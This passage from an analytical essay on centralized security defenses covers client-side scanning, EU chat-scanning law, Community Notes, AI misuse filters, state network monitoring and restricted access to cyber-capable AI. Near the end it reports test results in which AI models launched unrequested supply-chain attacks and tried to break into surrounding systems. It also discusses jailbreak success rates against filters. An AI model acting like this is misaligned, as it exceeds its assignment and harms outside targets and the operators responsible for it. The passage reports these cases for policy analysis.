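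The 30-match threshold was a good answer to the false-alarm problem. If the software wrongly matched one photo in a million, an innocent person with 100,000 photos would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false match. The chance of 30 would be practically zero if the errors were independent.

It did not address who controls the list. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen computer-security researchers, including Carmela Troncoso of the DP-3T project, argued that only policy keeps such a system from searching for other things governments dislike. The software works equally well with any list. They wrote that Britain, Australia and the EU already had laws that could force companies to change what they scan for. A secret list would also be a valuable target for foreign spies, who could try to bribe or hack the people compiling it. Apple's two-country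 rule would make this harder unless the two governments cooperated.

Like client-side scanning, antivirus software scans people's devices using a list from a central company. Abelson and colleagues argue that antivirus software does this for the device's owner, whereas client-side scanning works against her.

Somebody could change the list on a company's server just as easily, so this objection partly applies to all hash matching. Companies have extended the technique, and since 2016 some of the largest have shared hashes of terrorist propaganda. But people who distrust a server's list can move to an encrypted app. Client-side scanning on every device would remove that option, and it could also search notes and photos that never leave the phone.

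Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The following year it said it had dropped the plan because scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

Client-side scanning does well on only the first of the four questions that test whether a defense favors the many, because it protects children who cannot protect themselves. But a few organizations and companies control the list, users can't inspect it, and they can't refuse the scan if every phone has to run it. A government that got control of the list could search every phone in the country for a banned leaflet. Server-side hash matching gives its controllers some of the same power, but it is much easier to accept as long as people can still choose an encrypted service.

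### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call "Chat Control", that would have allowed compulsory client-side scanning. A court or an independent administrative authority could have issued "detection orders" to messaging companies, including those that used end-to-end encryption. Mondaq's *Chat Control* says an order could have lasted up to 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for grooming. Users and companies would have had the right to appeal.

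The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. The Council, which represents the member states, took two years longer to agree on a position. Pingen (2025) reports in *CSAM Regulation* that Denmark, which was chairing the Council, dropped compulsory scanning after failing to win support for it. The Council instead decided to make permanent a temporary exemption from privacy law that lets companies scan voluntarily.

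As a result, Parliament now supports compulsory searches and most governments support voluntary ones. Parliament's searches, though compulsory, would be more limited. They would need a judge's permission, target particular users and look only for known material. Voluntary searches are voluntary only for the company, which can scan all of its users' unencrypted messages without giving them a choice or suspecting any of them. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem.

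The temporary exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend it. When the governments tried to revive it in July, 314 members voted to reject their text and 276 voted against, but rejection at that stage required 360 votes, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains, so the attempt to block it failed. Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, including content that a device is about to encrypt, which rules out client-side scanning under the exemption. France recorded its "serious concern" about this in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The revived exemption runs until 3 April 2028.

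Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that, in negotiations on the permanent law on 29 September 2026, the institutions agreed on the tasks of a new EU Centre but not on private messages. The Centre is to keep a database of verified abuse material. A public agency would be easier to hold to account than a private organization that keeps such a list, but it would also influence filters across the EU.

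By late November the governments were losing patience. According to a leaked German cable described in Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), Ireland, which now chaired the Council, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups. Ireland denied having contacted them. Another leak, dated 1 December, contained an Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that this could bring back client-side scanning. In early December there was still no permanent law, and the negotiators hoped that the round scheduled for the 8th would be the last.

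### Community Notes

People mostly agree on what an abuse image is, but they often disagree about what is false. X, formerly Twitter, leaves that decision to volunteers, who write short corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and rate each other's notes. The post stays up, and a note appears under it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The core of X's published algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

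*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note's slant fits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. A note normally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

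Suppose *μ* is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1. All 900 raters in one camp find a note helpful, and all 100 in the other find it unhelpful. The note would win 90 percent of a simple vote. The formula fits these ratings with *f*ₙ = −0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.1, so the note stays hidden. In each camp, 85 percent of raters find a second note helpful. Its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.45, so it appears, although fewer raters found it helpful than the first. The real system adds penalties and further checks.

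Notes seem to work when they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that a note reduced later reposts by about 46 percent and likes by about 44 percent. But over a post's lifetime, reposts fell by only about 12 percent, because most reposting happened before the note appeared.

Delay and coverage are the main weaknesses. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. Those that did took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from over 100 in 2022. Some hidden notes are bad or unnecessary, so the 90 percent figure overstates the failure. But the algorithm also hides true notes on divisive subjects, which are often where people most want corrections.

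The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. In a 2024 JAMA study, researchers checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged about 97 percent of them accurate. The volunteers who write notes also rely on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking program with a system like X's, so the volunteers may have fewer fact-checks to cite.

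In July 2025 X began letting outside developers submit notes written by AI. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note needs the same support as any other from raters who usually disagree. This could shorten the delay before a note appears, since software can draft one within minutes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper by researchers from X and several universities, warned that AI could learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, and that too many drafts could overwhelm the volunteers. If a few models wrote most of the notes, one model's mistake could appear under thousands of posts.

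Community Notes does better on the four questions than any central filter for falsehoods. It protects readers across the political spectrum, and anyone can download the code and the ratings to check why a note appeared. A reader can ignore a note, and the worst that raters can do to an author is put a misleading correction under her post. But X owns the system and can change the formula or shut it down. In February 2025, in response to a dispute about the popularity of Ukraine's president, X's owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes. He said he was working to fix it, though the volunteers had no say in whether anything needed fixing.

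### Filters on AI services

An AI service has to withhold instructions for making a virus, since it can't leave them up with a correction attached. Developers train their models to refuse, and since 2025 some have added separate classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method. Staff write a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. The list might permit questions about how vaccines work and forbid instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. An AI model generates thousands of examples of each kind, and the company trains the classifiers on them. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on such classifiers for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI followed in July with its ChatGPT agent, in which a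 fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower model then judges whether the answer would be dangerous.

By Anthropic's own measurements, the classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of requests in the first tests on real traffic, and a more efficient version, which the company described in January 2026, lowered the refusal rate to about 0.05 percent.

Even the lower rate produces many mistakes. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly refused 0.05 percent of them, it would turn away 50,000 people's requests. Ten real attackers among its users would be hard to find among them. The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If one conversation in a thousand concerned advanced biology and all of the false refusals fell on those, the filter would block half of them.

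A false report can bring the police to someone's door, which is more serious than the nuisance of a false refusal. A company can therefore reasonably block a request on weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before it reports anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have also arranged to give vetted biologists less restricted access, which helps people at recognized institutions more than it helps a student working alone.

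Platforms with high thresholds for reporting can also fail to alert the police to dangerous users. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June over conversations about violence but had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. It later said it would refer such cases more readily. That may save lives, but the police will also receive more reports about people who were writing a crime novel or venting their anger.

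The company writes the rule, runs the filter and decides any appeal, so misuse filters are formally as centralized as a defense can be. But users can switch to a competitor, and the company learns little from the filter that it couldn't already read on its own servers. Users' freedom to go elsewhere also limits the protection, because anyone can run an openly available model without a filter. Like DNA order screening, misuse filters are a weakest-link defense, and they help only while unfiltered models are less capable than filtered ones.

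### Dangerous instructions and disputed speech

Central control suits a filter for mass-casualty instructions much better than a filter for disputed opinions. Nearly everyone opposes releasing a deadly virus, so a narrow rule against helping with it doesn't take sides between large groups of citizens. If the filter misses a single dangerous request, the result could be disastrous, whereas one more false post among millions rarely is. And if the filter wrongly blocks a biologist, they can still argue publicly against the rule.

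When a platform blocks someone's opinion, that person has less chance to present evidence that the rule is wrong. In April 2020, YouTube's chief executive said the site would remove content that contradicted the World Health Organization's recommendations. The WHO was then insisting that Covid was not airborne. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped because the question was still open. Both companies were trying to protect the public, but they made one authority's possible mistake much harder to correct.

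The same filtering techniques can block dangerous information or censor political topics. Chinese AI services refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A filter against biological weapons could also block such topics if they were added to its list of forbidden subjects, and users would see just another refusal. A reasonable safeguard would be for companies to publish the categories they block, even if they keep the technical details secret, and to let outside experts test whether the filter blocks anything else.

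Child abuse material resembles the mass-casualty case in that almost nobody defends it. But finding it means searching private messages, whereas an AI company can decline a request on its own service without doing so. Broad agreement about a crime makes it easier to justify a rule against it than to justify searching everyone's photos for evidence.

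## State monitoring of networks and restricted access to cyber-capable AI

A government that monitors networks for security may watch its own computers, offer other organizations a filter, collect the whole population's phone records, or require companies to report the flaws they find in software. These activities stop attackers in different ways and give the state different information.

| | How it stops attacks | What else it reveals |
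|---|---|---|
| Monitoring government networks | Software compares traffic with signs of known attacks | Whom officials communicate with |
| Optional protection for others | A filter blocks connections to malicious sites | Which sites an organization's staff look up |
| Bulk collection of communications records | Analysts search for people in contact with suspects | Who calls whom, and when, for nearly everyone |
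| Compulsory reporting of flaws | Officials warn defenders and press for patches | How to break into any system that still has the flaw |

### Watching the government's own computers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs EINSTEIN, a system that monitors traffic between civilian agencies and the internet. EINSTEIN 1 records which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. EINSTEIN 2 compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns that investigators had extracted from earlier attacks. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated could also block traffic that matched.

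Such a system mostly recognizes attacks that somebody has already described. From April 2017 to October 2018 it detected 379 of 39,171 incidents, or about 1 percent, according to White House budget office figures reported by The Washington Times (2018). The share is low partly because agencies also count stolen laptops and employee rule violations as incidents, and no sensor at the edge of a network could detect those.

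The SolarWinds intrusion was a more serious failure. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. The update exposed nearly 18,000 organizations, and the hackers then broke into a much smaller number, including several US agencies. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) said that EINSTEIN was not designed to detect an unknown threat like this one. The code contacted an internet address that nobody had yet listed as malicious. Commercial products missed it too. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating a break-in at its own network.

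EINSTEIN failed to raise an alarm about the SolarWinds attack, but its traffic records later helped investigators work out what had happened. CISA searched those records once private investigators had supplied the signs to look for. A CISA official says in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* that the search turned up suspicious traffic from a handful of agencies and helped identify further victims.

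Wyden asked whether agencies would have been better protected by setting their firewalls to block outgoing internet connections from the Orion servers. CISA agreed that this would have neutralized the malware, and said it had seen this happen on some networks. At least in this case, then, a simple local measure would have worked better than the central sensor. But CISA considered it impractical to dictate such settings to agencies with different needs, and it had no figures on how many had divided up their internal networks to slow intruders down.

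Much of what the public knows about EINSTEIN's part in the incident comes from CISA, the agency that runs it. The Homeland Security inspector general later audited CISA's ability to respond to major attacks and found the agency short of staff, secure workspace and backup communications. But an official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the audit did not cover EINSTEIN.

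Encryption has since made the contents of traffic harder to inspect. CISA retired EINSTEIN 2 and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated in 2024 and kept the traffic records. It has been moving its detection tools onto agencies' servers and workstations, where they can collect far more data on what an employee does. A government has a right to protect its own machines, and the data covers few outsiders except people who contact an agency. The main danger is to staff, since the same records could show which official had been in touch with a journalist.

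### Protection that others can refuse

Before a computer can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Britain's Protective DNS does these lookups for hospitals, councils and other public bodies, and withholds the address of any site on a list of malicious ones. Outside central government, organizations choose whether to use it.

In 2020 the service handled more than 237 billion requests and blocked nearly 105 million, or 0.04 percent, according to Information Security Buzz. The blocked requests were for nearly 160,000 sites, an average of about 650 each. One infected computer may try the same address hundreds of times, so 105 million blocked requests could represent far fewer prevented attacks. The latest counts are for 2022, when the service protected over 1,200 organizations and blocked 5 million requests connected with ransomware,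 according to *PDNS* by Nominet, the company that then ran it. Neither count of blocked requests measures how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is responsible for the service, is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. A log of lookups can reveal a good deal about an organization, such as which law firm or union its staff have been reading about, though it doesn't necessarily identify the employee. An organization that dislikes this can switch to a private company that does the same job.

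A newer service extends the protection to the public and needs less information about them. The NCSC sends its list of fraudulent and malicious sites to internet providers, which block them. Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked* reports nearly a billion blocked attempts in the service's first year or so. GCHQ doesn't need anyone's browsing records, but it helps decide which sites millions of people can open, many of whom will never have heard of the service. Because the service centralizes the blocklist rather than browsing records, the safeguard people need is a quick way to challenge a listing.

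### Everyone's phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly all calls carried by certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. The NSA kept them in a central database for five years. The public learned of this only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to the press.

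Before an analyst could search for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve all the numbers in contact with it, all the numbers in contact with those, and one further round of contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single approved search would cover 100 people in the first round, 10,000 in the second and a million in the third.

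The best evidence of what the program achieved comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board, an independent, bipartisan US agency whose members had access to classified files, could identify no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly the program supplied extra leads about known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

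The Board found no deliberate abuse. The NSA had broken the court's rules several times, but generally by accident, in a system too large and complicated to run without mistakes. The Board still concluded that the law did not authorize the program, and it warned of mission creep, blackmail and intimidation. It also thought that people with legitimate secrets, such as journalists' sources, would have reason to stop calling.

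Two of the five members opposed ending the program. One of them, Rachel Brand, objected that a preventive program cannot be judged only by whether it has already foiled a plot. She had a point, because terrorist attacks in the United States were rare, and a program can be useful before it has stopped one. But this program collected the records of a whole country, and that intrusion on privacy is hard to justify after seven years without a clear success.

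Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, which had to hand over any records connected with an approved number. The Board later found that the replacement program cost about $100 million over four years and only twice produced information the FBI didn't already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

This counts against the hope that collecting more data will by itself expose unknown attackers. It doesn't refute Bostrom, because his High-tech Panopticon would watch what people do with their hands, which reveals far more about a plot than a list of calls does. But governments are likely to start with records that are easy to collect, and in this case those records revealed a great deal about innocent people and very little about terrorists.

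### Reporting flaws to the state

An attacker can exploit a software flaw until the maker has written a patch and users have installed it. A zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about, is especially valuable. Anyone who holds a list of zero-days can use it to protect people or to hack them.

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. The same rule forbids researchers to publish a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. The rule can help defenders because the ministry can warn power companies early, and researchers in other countries also usually wait for a patch before publishing. But those researchers normally report the flaw to the product's maker, not the government.

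Within four months, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to tell it promptly about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component of a huge number of programs. An engineer at the Chinese company had found the flaw and told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, which was the quickest way to protect everyone.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go next. The rule requires the ministry to pass the reports to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. The emergency team runs a database that it shares with outside partners, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian spy agency) and a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would be to make companies report flaws to CISA and then invite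 the CIA and the NSA to join as partners.

This establishes a route for reported flaws to reach spies, but it doesn't show that spies used a particular flaw a company had been forced to report. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states flatly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government, but the commission is a body of the US Congress and not a neutral source.

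Evidence from outside the 2021 rule makes the suspicion much stronger. The Ministry of State Security has its own flaw database, and 151 private companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying the publication of critical flaws so that hackers could use them. Chinese hacking contests seem to serve the same purpose. A method of taking over iPhones won a prize at the Tianfu Cup in 2018 and was soon used against Uyghurs, before Apple had patched the flaw. According to Insurance Journal (2025), leaked chats from the Chinese hacking company i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the same contest.

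So compulsory reports very likely reach people who break into computers for the Chinese state. The rule does badly on all but the first of the four questions that test whether a defense favors the many. It may protect Chinese users whose products get patched sooner. But a ministry controls the reports, companies can't refuse to make them, outsiders can't see what happens to them, and the state can use an unpatched flaw in a phone against its owner.

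### Disclose or keep

American agencies also collect flaws, but they find or buy them, and companies have no general duty to hand over the ones they discover. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The rules, which the White House published in 2017, favor disclosure unless there is a clear overriding interest in secrecy, and they require officials to reconsider the flaws they keep. There are exceptions, such as flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement.

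The rules were published in response to the EternalBlue leak. For years, the NSA had kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and a tool called EternalBlue that exploited it. After losing control of the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, and about a third of England's hospital trusts had to cancel appointments or divert patients. The NSA isn't solely to blame, since many of those computers lacked the patch, but hospitals would have had years to install it if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw earlier.

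According to its first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 that officials had considered in earlier years. The figures don't include how many flaws it withheld, which an outsider would need to know to judge the process.

Keeping a software flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 6 percent of such flaws each year. At that rate, if an agency kept 100 flaws secret, outsiders would find about 6 in the first year and 46 within ten years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, they would find half in the first year. The agency would then get little use from most of its secrets, and keeping them would put everyone else at greater risk. AI that finds flaws quickly therefore gives both the US and Chinese governments a reason to disclose the flaws they know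 about.

Governments may draw the opposite conclusion. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that urges the United States to strengthen its own supply of exploits to remain competitive. The American process is better than the Chinese rule because civilian departments help decide what to do with a flaw and companies can report it directly to the product's maker. But the public must still trust that officials who want to use a flaw will be outvoted when they should be.

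### AI companies as gatekeepers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through *Project Glasswing*, whose launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

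About 150 organizations in more than 15 countries joined in June, including operators of power, water and health systems. Anthropic chose organizations whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The organizations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program for vetted security teams and created three tiers of access. It tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 with each tier's filters on a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. The table combines the rules and results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

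| Access | Who can get it | Successful trials out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | 0, all blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 4, with the other 46 blocked |
| Red Team | Organizations that test systems by simulating attacks, but not individuals | 34, none blocked |
| Specialized | A few organizations that test systems such as power grids | Not reported |

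According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest restricted model is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which it sells to the public. The two versions differ almost entirely in their filters, which block abilities in the public version that vetted customers are allowed to use.

Vetted customers accept monitoring in return for access. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' prompts to Mythos models and the models' responses for 30 days, though it is working on a system that would let companies store this data themselves. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the Specialized tier.

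OpenAI took a similar course. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests by experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to take control of the computer running the browser.

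OpenAI decided to sell Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. It also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's safety concerns may still be sincere, but a company that sells protection against hacking should not be the only judge of that protection or of which hacking tools are too dangerous to release.

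### Whether the caution is justified

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulated network had no defenders monitoring it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded targets. But many small companies and local governments have no one monitoring their networks either.

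The Institute found a different danger when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they trust, as in the SolarWinds case.

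OpenAI had reported nearly the reverse from its own test. In 56 percent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results can be right. Together they are a good reason to have outsiders test such a model before anyone, including approved defenders, gets unrestricted access.

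The filters on the public version are not perfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but similar attempts tend to fail together. Separate classifiers also check the conversation, and OpenAI can close the attacker's account. Even if one request succeeds, completing an attack takes much more than a single answer. The filters make misuse slower and riskier, which has some value if defenders use the extra time.

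### What the head start has achieved

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October in its scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic believes the real number is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. Nobody outside the program can check this estimate, and the partners that answered may have been the ones with the most to report.

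Fixing the flaws takes longer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far, about 7 percent of the number of flaws. When Anthropic announced its Cyber Mission (2026), a further program for infrastructure and open-source software, it conceded that the risk had not yet been reduced enough.

How long the head start lasts depends on when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. A single release would largely end it, because anyone could download the model and run it without a filter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so the estimate is also a fair guide to the open-weight lag.

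The table shows those lags applied to Mythos Preview, assuming companies keep releasing patches at the average pace of the first six months, about 1,550 a month.

| Lag | An open model matches Mythos Preview | Patches by then | Share of the 33,000 serious flaws fixed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | 6,200 | 19% |
| 7 months | November 2026 | 10,900 | 33% |
| 14 months | June 2027 | 21,700 | 66% |

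The last column is optimistic because it assumes that every patch fixes a serious flaw and that nobody finds new flaws. But patching could speed up as AI does more of it, and one patch may fix several flaws. The shortest lag looks too pessimistic, since the best open-weight model scored about 46 in late September on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the leading closed model. However, hacking skill may not match general ability exactly.

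Anthropic's own forecast falls in the same range. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's rating three months later, with safeguards. Restriction therefore probably gives defenders between six months and a little over a year for each new level of ability. That is enough time to fix many of the worst flaws in the most important software, but not all of them.

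### Who gets left outside

A good argument for a staggered release is that large defenders patch first, and their patches often protect everyone else. If the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw in Linux, a village clinic that runs Linux benefits without applying for access. A public release in April would have given the model to criminal gangs with plenty of people able to use it, as well as to the clinic, which has no staff who could.

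It works less well for organizations that install updates late. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched code with the old code, and AI makes that comparison much faster. On a benchmark for writing working attacks on publicly known flaws, Astra scored 100 percent, though OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. The clinic may therefore be in more danger after a large company publishes a patch, until somebody installs it.

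Many defenders can't get the better tools. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, maintainers and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners by June, at most one for every thousand in need. The October program is open to many more, and Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects. But an independent researcher still can't get Red Team access, however good her record. Defenders also run into filters meant for attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, which is why OpenAI made a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted.

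Even approved defenders can lose access suddenly. After Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to it. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organizations. The directive may have had good reasons behind it, but a foreign water company that had built its security checks around the model could only wait, with no vote in the country that made the decision.

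Monitoring approved customers creates a problem like that of the Chinese flaw database. When a bank asks Mythos to examine its code, the answer may describe an unfixed flaw that would let an attacker in. With 30 days of such answers from hundreds of important organizations, Anthropic's records would be among the most useful things a foreign spy could steal. A government that took control of the company, or ordered it to cooperate, could also use them. There is no sign that Anthropic has told American agencies about flaws in customers' code. But unless customers can keep the records on their own machines, they have to rely on Anthropic's promises and American law.

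Restricted access protects many people, since billions use the software that the partners are repairing. But two companies and one government control it, outsiders can't inspect how they choose applicants, and people who refuse to take part are still affected by the choices. The controllers could cut off a rival or a disfavored country, read about unpatched flaws, or use the unfiltered model for their own attacks. Restricted access fails the test of favoring the many, but releasing a model like Mythos Preview to everyone in the first few months after it appears would probably be worse. The case for restriction weakens as open models catch up, because it then does less to hold back attackers while smaller defenders still have to ask permission.

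## Central defenses with divided control

DP-3T warns people of possible infection without giving any server a record of whom they met, and SecureDNA splits its key among servers so that an intruder who breaks into one can't use the key. Both use divided control, which means that no single body can operate, redirect or read a central system. Designers can divide the information a system holds, the authority to act with it and the authority to change the system's rules. They can also limit how long the system runs before someone must renew it.

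### Revealing only the answer

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for systems that enforce agreed limits on who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A secret paper ballot does this by revealing the total while hiding each person's vote. A bomb-sniffing dog shows a guard whether a bag contains explosives without revealing its other contents.

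Most ways of sharing information are cruder. Whoever receives a copy of a record can usually do what they like with it. Facts also come in bundles, so a woman who shows her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her address. Appointing an overseer to prevent misuse lets one more person see all the information.

Cryptography can help with the last two problems. One question Trask and colleagues mention is the average weight of newborns in a city. Suppose three hospitals delivered 450 babies last month and don't want to show anyone their records. Each hospital adds up its babies' weights and splits the total into three random numbers that sum to it. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

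| | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C | Total weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 912 | −407 | −175 | 330 |
| Hospital B | −268 | 533 | 415 | 680 |
| Hospital C | 154 | 620 | −264 | 510 |
| Sum | 798 | 746 | −24 | 1,520 |

Each hospital publishes only the sum of its own column. The three sums add up to 1,520 kilograms, or 3.38 kilograms per baby, and no hospital has shown anyone its total, let alone a baby's record. (Real systems draw the numbers from a fixed range and let sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a single number reveals nothing about a hospital's total.) This method is called secure multi-party computation. A related tool, homomorphic encryption, lets one computer do arithmetic on encrypted data that it can't read, but requires far more computing power.

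The answer itself can still leak information. If one more baby is born and the total rises to 1,523.1 kilograms, anyone who compares the two answers learns that the baby weighed 3.1 kilograms. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. If no newborn weighs more than 6 kilograms, noise with an average size of 12 kilograms ensures that adding one baby makes any given answer at most about 1.65 times as likely. The noise changes the city's average by only about 27 grams. But someone who asked the same question a thousand times could average out the noise, so the system also has to limit the number of questions.

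Other tools check that the answer hasn't been falsified. Hospitals can sign their records and use zero-knowledge proofs to show an auditor that they did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights.

These methods work best for questions about populations. Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals, so it is poorly suited to helping police find one biologist who is making a virus. Secure computation could search every supplier's sales records and reveal only the customers who had bought a suspicious combination of materials. But the same calculation could find everyone who had bought a banned book, and it would protect the other customers' privacy just as well. Someone still has to decide which questions the system will be used to answer. Trask and colleagues concede that their tools are morally neutral, and that people should ask whom an arrangement is ideal for.

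### Buterin's hardware pause

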